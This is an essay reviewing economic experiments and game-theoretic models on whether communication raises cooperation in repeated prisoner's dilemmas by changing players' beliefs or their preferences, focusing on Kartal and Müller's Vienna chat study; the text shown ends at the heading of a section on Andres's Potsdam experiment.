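# Why Communication Raises Cooperation in Repeated Social Dilemmas: Changed Preferences or Changed Beliefs

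## The repeated dilemma and what talk could change

In a social dilemma, each person earns more by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if none do. Competing firms, countries that share a climate and couples that share a kitchen all face versions of it. Economists and psychologists study social dilemmas in the laboratory using games played for money, and they have known since the late 1950s that people cooperate more when they can talk to each other. Promises in these experiments are not binding, so a player can promise to cooperate, break the promise and keep the money. Researchers disagree about why talking still raises cooperation. Some think it changes what people expect of one another, while others think it changes what people want.

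The effect of communication on cooperation is well established. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effect sizes and found an average of d = 1.01, which means that cooperation was about one standard deviation higher with talk than without it. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46), and talk raised cooperation more in large groups than in small ones. Whether people talked before or during a repeated dilemma made no statistically significant difference.

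Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) found a smaller average effect in a later and larger synthesis, *Institutions and Cooperation*. It covers six decades of experiments on prisoner's dilemmas and on public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to pay into a common pot. Of the nine features they examined, communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) raised cooperation most. Across 191 effects from 76 studies, communication had an average effect of d = 0.464, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.340 to 0.587 (*Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*). The interval within which a new study's effect should fall is far wider, from −0.69 to 1.62. Communication therefore almost certainly raises cooperation on average, but in some settings it may have no effect or even reduce it.

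Most of this evidence comes from games whose end the players could foresee. Among the cooperation rates that Jin and colleagues compared across studies, 1,302 came from games with a known end and 362 from games with an unknown end. The dispute about beliefs and preferences mainly concerns games with an unknown end, because even a player who cares only about money can have good reason to cooperate in them.

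### The game and its thresholds

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment payoff P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation payoff T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S, and experimenters usually also require 2R > T + S, so that taking turns exploiting each other earns less than steady cooperation.

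Played once, the game gives a money-maximiser no reason to cooperate, since T exceeds R and P exceeds S. In theory, repeating it a fixed number of times does not change this. Both players will defect in the last round whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Experimenters therefore end the game at random. After each round it continues with probability δ, the continuation probability, which plays the same role as a discount factor in economic theory. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). One complete game with the same partner is called a supergame.

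*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0 and δ = 0.8 in an experiment whose participants played either a chatbot or one another. Each player saw without error what the other had done, and a supergame lasts five rounds on average. If players choose between always defect and grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects in every later round, their expected earnings over the whole supergame are as follows.

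| Own strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner plays always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

Two grim-trigger players each earn 30 in each of five expected rounds, for a total of 150. A defector who meets a grim-trigger player earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the four expected rounds after that, for a total of 105. The grim-trigger player earns 0 and then 17 in each of those four rounds, for a total of 68. Two defectors each earn 17 in all five rounds, for a total of 85. Considering only these two strategies leaves out little here, because tit-for-tat, the other strategy people commonly choose, copies the partner's last move and so produces the same moves as grim trigger against a defector, a grim-trigger player or another tit-for-tat player.

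How patient must players be for cooperation to hold together at all? Suppose a player is certain that the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating is then worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35.

Above this critical discount factor, grim trigger by both players is an equilibrium, since neither gains by departing from it. The sucker's payoff does not appear in the formula because a player who is certain that the partner is playing grim trigger never expects to receive it.

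Real players are uncertain about their partner's strategy. Suppose a player believes the partner will play grim trigger with probability p and always defect otherwise. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger earns 45 more than always defect if the partner plays grim trigger (150 versus 105) and 17 less if the partner always defects (68 versus 85). Grim trigger therefore earns at least as much on average when 45p ≥ 17(1 − p), that is, when p is at least 17/62, or about 0.27, so a player who expects three partners in ten to play grim trigger should cooperate.

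A common benchmark for uncertainty is an even chance. Grim trigger is risk dominant if it is the better choice when the partner is equally likely to play either strategy, and putting p = ½ into the comparison gives

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S) = 24/37 ≈ 0.65.

Anwar and Georgalos give the same number as the threshold for a different family of strategies, called semi-grim, which respond alike to being exploited and to having exploited the partner. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes the general condition for any belief p. In the original payoffs it comes to

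δ*(p) = [p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)] / [p(T − P) + (1 − p)(P − S)].

The more a player trusts the partner, the less patience cooperation requires. The threshold is exactly 0.8 at p = 17/62, 24/37 at even odds (p = 1/2), and 0.35 at certainty (p = 1). Andres normalises the gain from defecting on a cooperator as g = (T − R)/(R − P) and the loss from cooperating with a defector as l = (P − S)/(R − P), which are 7/13 and 17/13 here. The equilibrium threshold is then g/(1 + g), and the risk-dominance threshold is (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

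The risk-dominance threshold is also related to the ratio K = (R − P)/(T − S), which Jin and colleagues use in their meta-analysis to measure how well the players' interests agree. A low K means sharp conflict. K and the threshold always add up to one, and in the example K is 13/37. According to the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, communication raises cooperation more when K is low, which in a repeated game is when cooperating is riskiest. This is what one would expect if talk relieved people's doubts about their partners. It could also be that many people cooperate anyway where interests mostly agree, so talk has less left to improve.

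Messages don't change T, R, P, S or δ, so the same strategies form equilibria whether or not the players can talk. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Anwar and Georgalos point out that the equilibrium players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Standard theory allows talk to affect that expectation but gives no reason why it must, and the usual criteria for choosing among equilibria give the same value of p whether or not the players have talked.

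### Why a promise to cooperate need not convince

Economists call such messages cheap talk because they commit nobody and do not directly affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that these messages still affect what everyone earns if people respond to them. Whether people should respond depends on the speaker's interests, which Farrell and Rabin illustrate with a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in a job that does not suit her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. Both cases also have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker may as well talk at random. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd when the two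 share interests and a language, because people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

In the repeated dilemma, players have a motive to announce "I will cooperate" whether or not they intend to, because either way they earn more if the partner cooperates. In the table of earnings, a player who intends to cooperate earns 150 if the partner plays grim trigger and 68 if not, while a player who intends to defect earns 105 and 85 respectively. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990 about a one-round coordination game with the same structure, and concluded that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". This literature describes such a message as not self-signalling, because the speaker wants the listener to believe it even when it is false.

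The message is, however, self-committing. If the partner believes it and plays grim trigger, the speaker does best by carrying it out, earning 150 instead of 105. Repetition creates this property. In a single round, a player whose partner believes the promise would earn 37 by breaking it and 30 by keeping it. Breaking it also earns more in the repeated game when δ is below 0.35. Farrell and Rabin recognized the force of Aumann's argument but still suspected that players would reach the better outcome by talking.

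Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement with students in Barcelona. In each pair, one player marked an intended action on a form, the other read it, and both then chose. They played for ten periods with changing partners. In three coordination games of Aumann's type, pairs reached the better outcome 86% of the time with messages and between 13% and 21% of the time without. In a control using an ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemma, senders announced cooperation 79% of the time, but players cooperated 10% of the time.

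This contrast bears on whether communication changes beliefs or preferences. The same kind of form, marked by the same kind of student, had a large effect when a sender who was believed would do best to follow through, and almost none otherwise. If people disliked going against their written word, that dislike should have had some effect in the prisoner's dilemma too. But marking a form for an anonymous stranger is a very limited kind of communication, and a conversation in the players' own words may create obligations that the form did not. Behaviour also moved closer to what Aumann expected when senders had to fix their action before writing the message.

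### Changed beliefs, changed preferences and the cases between

The condition 45p ≥ 17(1 − p) makes the rival explanations precise. On the belief-based account, talk leaves the players' preferences unchanged and affects only p, by raising or sharpening their expectation that the partner will cooperate. In Andres's model, which builds on this idea, talk raises p above one half but never to certainty.

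On the preference-based account, talk changes the 45 and the 17, which measure how much cooperating is worth to the player. The simplest version is a lying cost, a loss that players feel when they act against what they said. Suppose a woman believes there is a 20% chance that her partner will play grim trigger. Cooperating has an expected gain of 9 points (0.2 × 45) and an expected loss of 13.6 (0.8 × 17), so without talk she defects. If she promises to cooperate, and breaking the promise would feel as bad as losing 5 points, she cooperates, though she trusts her partner no more than before. She would also cooperate if she didn't mind breaking promises but the conversation had raised her belief from 20% to 30%. An observer who sees only her choice cannot tell whether talk changed her preferences or her beliefs.

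Guilt aversion lies between the two accounts. A guilt-averse player dislikes giving a partner less than she thinks the partner expected, so what she wants depends on a second-order belief, a belief about what the partner believes. Suppose she thinks that a grim-trigger partner puts probability q on her cooperating. That partner expects 68 + 82q points and receives 68 if she defects, which is 82q less. If she feels half a point of guilt for each missing point, and none toward a partner who defects, then a rise in q from 0.3 to 0.9 makes her cooperate at the same 20% belief. Talk that raises q changes only a belief and leaves her sensitivity to guilt the same, but it changes what she wants to do because that belief affects how unpleasant defecting is.

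Some people may bring to the laboratory a taste for cooperation, a private trait that makes mutual cooperation worth more to them than its money payoff. If it is worth 5 extra points a round, the advantage of grim trigger against a cooperator rises from 45 to 70, and the belief required falls from 0.27 to just under 0.20. Even if this taste is fixed, talk may help by letting two people who have it recognise each other. Their preferences then partly explain why they cooperate, but the conversation changed only their beliefs. The conversation might instead create the taste, for example by making a stranger likeable. Only in that case are preferences endogenous, meaning that they depend on what happens in the interaction. Kartal and Müller explain cooperation by tastes of this sort, and Andres describes their model as one of endogenous preferences. That label fits only if talk in the model creates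 the taste, rather than helping people recognise it in each other.

Aumann's problem arises again if chat raises cooperation by revealing players' fixed tastes. A selfish player would like to pass for a cooperative one, so this explanation usually has to assume that selfish players dislike lying or do it badly. Otherwise they would say the same things as cooperative players, and their partners would learn nothing from the chat.

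Cooperation rates alone therefore cannot show whether communication changes preferences or beliefs. The rate in an experiment is the share of players whose belief exceeds their personal threshold, so talk can raise it by lifting beliefs or by lowering thresholds. A comparison of treatments with and without chat might show cooperation rising from, say, half of the players to nine in ten, but any mixture of the two changes could produce that increase.

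Other data can narrow the possible explanations. If the continuation probability is below 0.35, no belief about the partner makes grim trigger pay in money, so any cooperation that talk produces there must have some motive besides money. That cooperation still would not show that talk had changed anyone's preferences, since talk might only have let two people with a strong fixed taste for cooperation recognize each other. Changing the sucker's payoff can test whether talk has removed doubt about the partner, because that payoff matters only to players who still have doubts.

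Experimenters can also ask players what they expect. On the belief-based account, people who report the same p in the same game should cooperate equally often whether or not they have talked. If those who talked cooperate more, their thresholds have probably fallen. This test depends on the reports, which can mislead. A player who has come to dislike defecting may well assume that the partner feels the same, and the change in preferences then appears in the data as a change in beliefs.

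## Tastes for cooperation: Kartal and Müller's chat experiment

In *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, Kartal and Müller (2018) tested communication in a game where cooperating never earns a player more money than defecting, whatever the player believes about the partner. Each player earns 32 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. After each round the game continues with probability 0.5, so a supergame lasts two rounds on average. Grim trigger can be an equilibrium between money-maximisers only if that probability is at least (50 − 32)/(50 − 25) = 0.72.

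Over a whole supergame, grim trigger earns 64 points against a grim-trigger partner, while always defect would earn 75. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger earns 37 and always defect 50. A player who cares only about money therefore loses 11 points by cooperating with a cooperator and 13 by cooperating with a defector. More trust reduces the expected loss from 13 towards 11 but never turns it into a gain. Andres's critical discount factor falls as trust rises, but in this game it cannot fall below 0.72, so his belief-based model predicts that talk should make no difference. But 17% of players cooperated in the first round of a supergame without talk, and 79% did with it. Something other than money must have moved them, though it need not have been very strong, because at €0.007 a point cooperating cost between 8 and 9 cents a supergame.

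Kartal and Müller's candidate explanation is a taste for cooperation. Suppose a player values mutual cooperation at *m* extra points a round. Two cooperators can expect two rounds together, so the 11-point loss becomes a gain of 2*m* − 11. A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p* breaks even when *p*(2*m* − 11) = 13(1 − *p*), which gives *m* = (13 − 2*p*)/(2*p*).

| Belief that the partner will cooperate | Extra value of mutual cooperation needed per round |
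|---|---|
| 0.17 (the first-round rate without talk) | 37 points |
| 0.50 | 12 points |
| 0.79 (the first-round rate with chat) | 7.2 points |
| 0.91 (the rate after two cooperative messages) | 6.1 points |
| 1 | 5.5 points |

In the top row of the table, where trust is lowest, a player would cooperate only if they valued mutual cooperation at more than twice the 32 points it pays. In the bottom row, where trust is highest, a taste for cooperation worth about 4 cents a round is enough. Talk could therefore lead people with a modest taste for cooperation to cooperate just by raising their trust.

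### How many people cooperate when tastes are private

Kartal and Müller give each player a trait γ, which only that player knows. Everyone knows the distribution F from which the traits come. The utility of a round, u, depends on the player's own move, the partner's move and γ. Players choose between always defect and a conditionally cooperative strategy, such as grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating. The net benefit of the cooperative strategy is

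Π(δ, p, γ) = p[u(C,C,γ)/(1 − δ) − u(D,C,γ) − δu(D,D,γ)/(1 − δ)] + (1 − p)[u(C,D,γ) − u(D,D,γ)],

where the first letter in each bracket is the player's own move and the second is the partner's. The first square bracket holds the gain from cooperating with a cooperator, and the second the loss from cooperating with a defector. For a selfish player in the Vienna game they are −11 and −13.

Three assumptions do most of the work. The net benefit rises with γ. Some people have so little taste for cooperation that they would defect even on a partner who was certain to cooperate. And at least one type would cooperate even if the only other cooperators were people with tastes stronger than her own. Under these assumptions there is an equilibrium with a cutoff type γ*: everyone above it cooperates and everyone below it defects. The cutoff type is exactly indifferent, so

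Π(δ, 1 − F(γ*), γ*) = 0.

The belief p now equals 1 − F(γ*), the share of people who actually cooperate. In Andres's model, p is an assumption about how talk affects trust. Here the equilibrium determines p, so Kartal and Müller call their theory a model of endogenous strategic risk.

In their Proposition 1, the share of cooperators falls if the sucker's payoff falls, the temptation payoff rises or the continuation probability falls. It rises if the whole distribution of tastes shifts upwards.

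The model does not predict a single level of cooperation, however, because a game can have several cutoffs. Kartal and Müller illustrate their assumptions with the Vienna payoffs and a taste that makes mutual cooperation worth 32 to the power γ, where γ is uniformly distributed between 1 and 1.25. Mutual cooperation is then worth 32 points to the least cooperative person and 76 to the most cooperative. In one equilibrium 75% of players cooperate, and in another about 20% do. The lower one is unstable because if slightly fewer people cooperated, the marginal cooperator would switch to defecting, and then the next. Universal defection is also an equilibrium.

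Kartal and Müller compare the most cooperative equilibrium of the game with communication to that of the game without it. But people who cannot talk might be stuck in a worse equilibrium, and a conversation might move them to a better one. This would change their expectations but not their tastes, and it could raise cooperation by much more than the difference between the two best equilibria.

### Moving in turn and talking first

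To see what reduces strategic risk, Kartal and Müller compare the ordinary game with two variants that have the same payoffs and δ. In the sequential game, one player moves first in every round and the other sees that move before choosing. According to Proposition 2, a second mover who has seen cooperation bears no strategic risk, so she cooperates whenever Π(δ, 1, γ) is positive, which in the Vienna game means a taste for cooperation of at least 5.5 points. The first mover knows this, so she expects more cooperation than a player in the simultaneous game can, and cooperating is less risky for her too. The proposition therefore implies that second movers who have seen cooperation cooperate most, followed by first movers and then by players who move simultaneously.

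Chat before the choice can have the same effect for both players at once, provided that some people who intend to defect do not claim they will cooperate. Kartal and Müller assume that everyone who means to cooperate says so, and cooperates if the partner agrees. They also assume that some of those who mean to defect admit it or stay silent, because many people dislike lying. The honesty rate is the share of intending defectors who admit it or stay silent.

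Suppose that 40% of people are willing to cooperate and that half of the rest lie. Of every 100 people, 40 agree to cooperate and mean it, and another 30 agree but intend to defect. The chance that a partner who agrees will cooperate is then 40/70, or 57%. Without talk, the chance that a partner will cooperate would be 40%, and with talk but no liars, a partner who agrees would always cooperate. In the Vienna game, the taste for cooperation that a person needs in order to cooperate falls from 15 points without talk to 10 if half the defectors lie, and to 5.5 if none do. If every defector lied, the most cooperative equilibrium would be the same with chat as without it.

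Proposition 3 ranks the games by how many pairs reach mutual cooperation. Chat produces more such pairs than no chat at any honesty rate above zero, and more than the sequential game if the honesty rate is high enough. The proposition concerns pairs because honest talk can reduce the number of individuals who cooperate. In Kartal and Müller's illustration, 75% of players cooperate in the first round without talk, so both players cooperate in 57% of pairs. With fully honest talk, 82% are willing to cooperate, but only with each other, so both players cooperate in 67% of pairs and neither does in the rest. The first-round cooperation rate falls from 75% to 67%, but no one is exploited.

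Everything in this argument holds with tastes fixed.

### Messages that change the distribution of tastes

Kartal and Müller suggest, right after Proposition 3, that talk may also change what people want. A player may feel reciprocity towards someone who proposes mutual cooperation or declares an intention to cooperate, and chat probably makes the partner seem less anonymous. In that case, they write, people who receive "nice" communication have tastes from a new distribution F′ that first-order stochastically dominates F. This means that the share of people above any given level of taste is at least as large under F′ as under F, and at some levels larger. By the last part of Proposition 1, this shift increases cooperation, in addition to any effect talk has by revealing types.

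This is the actual endogenous-preference claim, because the taste for cooperation now depends on what the partner wrote. If a friendly message added 3 points a round to the taste of everyone who received it, people whose taste had been between 2.5 and 5.5 points would start cooperating, even though they were already certain that their partner would cooperate. Kartal and Müller make this claim only as a remark, and none of their propositions depends on it. They make a similar remark about the sequential game, where seeing the first mover cooperate might increase the second mover's taste for cooperation in the same way.

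The remark did shape the experiment. If tastes are fixed, one conversation before the first round should raise cooperation as much as a conversation before every round. Kartal and Müller guessed that pairs could sustain reciprocity more easily if they kept talking, so they let them chat before each round. They did not run a treatment with only one conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra talk mattered.

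Andres's 2023 description of the model as one of "endogenous preferences" therefore fits the remark much better than the model. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, cites the same work as evidence that communication reduces strategic uncertainty, which is closer to what the propositions are about. Kartal and Müller's own summaries continue to describe fixed differences between people. The abstract in the Tinbergen Institute's *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* (2022) refers to "heterogeneous preferences for cooperation and defection" and to incomplete information about the opponent's preferences, and mentions no tastes that change during play. The paper has gone through several versions without appearing in a journal. Kartal and Müller's research centre in Vienna, VCEE, lists it in *Cooperation and Trust* as a working paper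 dated 2025.

### The experiment in Vienna

Kartal and Müller recruited 280 people at the University of Vienna and assigned each to one treatment. Of these, 74 played the simultaneous game, 138 played the sequential game, and 68 played the simultaneous game with free-form chat before every round. They divided each treatment into six groups and paired people only within a group. Everyone played many supergames with changing partners. The simultaneous groups all completed 60 supergames, but the chat groups completed only 29 to 48 because chatting took time. Each player in the sequential game was either a first or a second mover throughout.

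Kartal and Müller took the payoffs from an earlier experiment by the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, who had found that these payoffs led to little cooperation. They chose this game because the low cooperation left room for the variants to make a difference.

| Percentage cooperating | Simultaneous | First movers | Second movers who saw cooperation | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round of the first supergame | 32 | 36 | 76 | 74 |
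| First rounds of all supergames | 17 | 31 | 62 | 79 |
| All rounds of all supergames | 17 | 30 | 67 | 75 |

Both players cooperated in 5% of all rounds in the simultaneous game, 20% in the sequential game and 66% with chat. Each of these differences is significant at the 1% level, and their order matches the model's prediction when honesty is high enough. Mutual cooperation varied considerably among the six groups in each treatment. It ranged from 47% to 90% in the chat groups, but even the lowest of these rates was above the 28% in the most cooperative sequential group. Not all experiments on similar games agree with this result. Andres cites work by Boczoń and colleagues in which the benefit of talk dissipated once defection was the only equilibrium.

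The 17% who cooperated without chat look more like people who were experimenting or made mistakes than people with a very strong taste for cooperation. Kartal and Müller estimated the shares of different strategies that best fit the choices, allowing for errors in carrying them out. In the simultaneous game without chat, always defect had a share of 90%. With chat, its share was 6%, while tit-for-tat had 49% and grim trigger 30%.

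Two outside coders, who could not see anyone's choices, read the chats. The most common content was a proposal that both players cooperate, which appeared in about a third of the cases on which the coders agreed. The coders also rated how strongly each player's chat signalled an intention to cooperate, using a five-point scale. They often disagreed about whether a cooperative signal was weak or strong, so Kartal and Müller merged the ratings into three categories, defective, neutral and cooperative. The coders agreed on these 90% of the time.

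In first rounds, players cooperated 91% of the time after both had sent cooperative messages, 30% of the time after both had sent neutral ones, and never after both had sent defective ones. Both players cooperated in 85% of the pairs that had exchanged cooperative messages, and in 29% of the pairs in which one message was cooperative and the other neutral. Players had exchanged cooperative messages before about four in five of the first-round choices that the coders could classify, and before 93% of all first-round mutual cooperation.

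We can learn little about beliefs and preferences from these figures. Someone who already intends to cooperate is likely to write that she will, so the gap between 91% and 30% reflects who sends which message as well as how the message affects the reader. A player who reads a cooperative reply may trust her partner more, like him more, or feel bound by her own message, and the coders would record the same exchange in each case.

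The neutral chats, which include silence and small talk, are more informative. In the first five supergames, about half of the players in these chats went on to cooperate, but that share later fell to zero. If contact alone made people like strangers enough to cooperate with them, some cooperation should have continued after neutral chats. But by then, everyone who meant to cooperate may have learned to propose it, leaving only people who didn't mean to cooperate in the neutral chats.

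Talk mattered most at the start. In later rounds, a partner's cooperation in the previous round raised the likelihood of cooperating by 65 percentage points, while exchanging cooperative rather than neutral messages raised it by 28 points. Pairs that had established cooperation often kept cooperating without mentioning it.

### Second movers as a ceiling

The sequential treatment allows a test of the fixed-taste account. In the model, a second mover who has seen her partner cooperate has no doubt left about her partner. A player in the chat treatment can at best be equally certain, and is usually a little less certain, because the partner's promise may be false. Anyone whose taste is strong enough to make her cooperate after a chat would therefore also have cooperated as a second mover after seeing her partner cooperate. If tastes are fixed and the people in the two treatments are alike,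 the cooperation rate with chat cannot exceed the rate among second movers who have seen cooperation.

In first rounds that ceiling was 62%, and the rate with chat was 79%, a difference significant at the 1% level. The gap is wider for pairs. If 62% of people are willing to cooperate and the computer pairs them at random, two willing players meet about 39% of the time. With chat, both players cooperated in 70% of first rounds, more than the 62% possible even if willing players always met each other. In the strategy estimates, "always defect" accounts for 38% of second movers, who bear no risk in the first round, but only 6% of players who could chat.

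Chat therefore seems to have done more than remove doubt about the partner's next move. Friendly messages may have strengthened people's taste for cooperation, which would explain the gap, but there are several other possible explanations.

In the first round of the first supergame, players with chat cooperated about as often as second movers reciprocated cooperation. Of the 68 players with chat, 50 cooperated (74%), and of the 25 second movers who saw cooperation, 19 reciprocated (76%). Both players cooperated in 21 of the 34 chat pairs, close to the 20 or so (58%) expected if willing players met at random. Fixed tastes fit these numbers closely. The two groups diverged later, as second movers became less willing to reciprocate and players with chat became more cooperative. Dozens of good conversations may have built up a taste for cooperation. Second movers may equally have lost patience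 because more than two-thirds of first movers in their treatment defected. In that case, the second movers' behaviour needs explaining, rather than the effect of chat.

Over all rounds, the figures are 67% for second movers and 75% with chat, a difference that is not significant even at the 10% level. This comparison is weaker evidence for the fixed-taste account than it looks. After the first round, first movers are more likely to keep cooperating with partners who have reciprocated, so willing second movers are over-represented in later observations. The chat figure has no such selection, since it includes everyone's choices whatever their partners did. Comparing first rounds is fairer, though it leaves out the later rounds in which pairs could keep talking.

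Second movers also face more uncertainty than the model allows, because they have seen one cooperative move and do not know whether another will follow. Suppose a second mover thinks that the first mover will keep cooperating with probability *q* and otherwise defect from the second round on. Cooperating now and defecting whenever the partner does is worthwhile if her taste is at least (18 − 7*q*)/(1 + *q*) points a round. This threshold is 5.5 at *q* = 1, as before, but 8 at *q* = ⅔. Such doubt would be reasonable, since first movers cooperated in 31% of first rounds while Kartal and Müller estimate that 72% of them were playing always defect, which suggests that some cooperative openings were lapses or experiments. A player with chat who expected the observed 91% cooperation needed a taste of only 6.1 points. People with tastes between 6.1 and 8 points would then cooperate after a chat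 and defect as second movers, with no change in taste.

The chat groups were also small. Each had 10 or 12 members who played 29 to 48 supergames, so any two of them met roughly three to five times on average. Players can't recognise a stranger from a choice between two buttons, but they may well recognise each other's way of writing. If they did, a betrayed partner could retaliate in a later supergame, and players could expect more future interaction than a continuation probability of 0.5 implies. Andres avoided this problem in his experiment by never pairing the same two people twice.

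Finally, the lying costs that Kartal and Müller assume could lead even a purely selfish player to cooperate. Suppose her partner will cooperate if they agree to. Refusing to agree leads to mutual defection and earns her 50 points on average over the supergame. Promising and then defecting earns 75 points, less whatever she feels about breaking her word. Promising and keeping the promise earns 64. If breaking her word costs her more than 11 points, she does best to promise and cooperate. In the 2018 proof, Kartal and Müller check that lying costs stop such a player from promising and then defecting, but they do not consider that she might prefer to promise and cooperate. A lying cost of about 8 cents could therefore raise cooperation above the ceiling without strengthening anyone's taste for cooperation.

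The 17-point gap in first rounds is thus evidence against the simplest reading of the model, in which talk only helps people with fixed tastes find each other. It does not show that changed tastes are the reason. The treatments also had different participants, and the chat treatment had only 68 people in six groups, so the size of the gap is uncertain even if its direction is not. A cleaner design would have the same people play the sequential game as second movers and also play with chat. If someone defected on a cooperator in the sequential game but cooperated after a conversation, a difference between groups could not explain the change.

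### Groups sorted by taste

Whether or not talking changes people's tastes for cooperation, the model requires that those tastes exist beforehand and affect repeated play. Earlier experiments had mostly tested for this by looking for a correlation between cooperation in repeated games and generosity in another task, such as donating money, with mixed results. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, point out that such correlations can mislead, because selfish people may cooperate for strategic reasons and people who like to cooperate may defect because they expect others to. To address this, they controlled who played with whom.

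Kölle and colleagues first had participants play a single sequential prisoner's dilemma for money. Mutual cooperation paid €15 each and mutual defection €10, while a defector who met a cooperator received €25 and the cooperator nothing. Each participant stated what she would do as second mover if the first mover cooperated. Kartal and Müller's second movers faced the same decision, but with future rounds to consider. Kölle and colleagues classified those who would cooperate, and so choose €15 over €25, as prosocial and the rest as selfish. Participants then played 20 supergames with the same payoffs in groups of ten that were all prosocial, all selfish or mixed. The experimenters told them which kind of group they were in, and nobody could send messages.

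The continuation probability was 0.6, below the 0.67 that money-maximisers need to sustain cooperation. Prosocial groups cooperated 72% of the time and selfish groups 18%. When the experimenters did not announce the composition of the groups, the rates were 68% and 22%. When they raised the continuation probability enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation too, the rates were 85% and 40%. An earlier version, *Social Preferences under the Shadow of the Future* (Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi, 2023), reports 1,074 participants across these experiments. The prosocial participants were also more agreeable and more inclined to follow norms in a separate task, but did not differ from the selfish ones in intelligence or attitudes to risk.

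This is good evidence for the last part of Proposition 1, that a population with stronger tastes cooperates more, and it comes from people who could not influence each other's tastes by talking. Announcing that everyone in the group had chosen to return cooperation, which is close to what perfectly honest chat would achieve, raised the cooperation rate of prosocial groups by only about four percentage points. Without the announcement, these groups apparently learned the same thing by playing twenty supergames. In the unsorted groups of the Vienna experiment, by contrast, first-round cooperation without chat fell from 32% to an average of 17% as players gained experience.

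The two experiments are only roughly comparable, because their incentives differ. In Kölle and colleagues' game, a player who is sure their partner will cooperate needs a taste for cooperation worth only €1 a round, a fifth of the €5 that each player gains from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In Kartal and Müller's game, the corresponding taste is 5.5 points, almost four-fifths of the 7-point gain. Still, Kölle and colleagues got 72% cooperation without communication only after removing everyone who would defect on a cooperator, whereas Kartal and Müller got 79% with chat in a harsher game without removing anyone. Either most of their 68 chat participants would have passed the prosocial test, or the conversations persuaded people who would have failed it to cooperate.

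## Communication as a rise in trust: Andres's sucker's payoff experiment

In the Vienna game, cooperation was unprofitable however much players trusted each other. In Andres's game, enough trust makes it profitable. Two cooperators earn 90 points each in every round, and two defectors earn 80. If only one player defects, the defector earns 100, while the cooperator earns 70 in the mild version of the game and nothing in the harsh version. After each round the game continues with probability 0.75, so a supergame lasts four rounds on average. Money-maximisers who trust each other completely can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least 0.5. A selfish player will therefore cooperate in either version if she trusts her partner enough, and Andres explains the effect of communication only by a rise in that trust.

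### How doubt enters the threshold

If her partner plays grim trigger, a selfish player expects 360 points from playing grim trigger herself and 340 from always defecting, so cooperating gains her 20 points. If her partner always defects, she expects 320 points from always defecting, but grim trigger earns her only 310 in the mild game and 240 in the harsh one. Cooperating then loses her 10 points in the mild game and 80 in the harsh one.

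In the mild game, cooperating is worthwhile when 20p ≥ 10(1 − p), where p is the probability a player assigns to the other player cooperating. This requires p to be at least 1/3. In the harsh game the condition is 20p ≥ 80(1 − p), which requires p to be at least 0.8. Andres paid one euro for 180 points, so a player in the harsh game was weighing a gain of 11 cents against a loss of 44 cents.

The general condition has the same form. Compared with mutual defection, cooperating with a grim-trigger player earns an extra R − P in every round, and defecting on one earns an extra T − P once. Cooperating with a defector loses P − S once. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good as always defect when

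p[(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P)] ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

Solving for δ gives the same critical discount factor as before, rearranged so that the player's doubt appears in only one place:

δ*(p) = 1 − (R − P) / [(T − P) + (P − S)(1 − p)/p].

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds that the partner is a defector, and it multiplies the loss P − S. If the player is certain that her partner is not a defector, the odds are zero and the sucker's payoff drops out. If she has any doubt, a lower sucker's payoff makes the denominator larger and raises the threshold. Andres sets p at one half for players who cannot talk and between one half and one for players who can.

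| Belief that the partner plays grim trigger | Threshold in the mild game | Threshold in the harsh game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each column falls as trust rises, so talk should increase cooperation in both games. The two columns meet only in the last row, where no doubt remains. If talk removed all doubt, players who had talked would cooperate equally often in the mild and harsh games, so any difference between the games would mean that some doubt remained. The gap narrows slowly, from 0.23 at a belief of 0.5 to 0.21 at 0.75 and 0.13 at 0.9, so a moderate rise in trust should leave most of the effect of the sucker's payoff in place.

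Andres based the game, and the assumption of even odds without communication, on *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011). They derived from a set of axioms a critical discount factor that is strictly higher than the usual one and depends on the sucker's payoff. When they changed payoffs in ways for which the two thresholds gave different predictions, cooperation changed as theirs predicted. Their participants could not talk, so Andres asked whether the result holds when participants can.

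### The experiment in Potsdam

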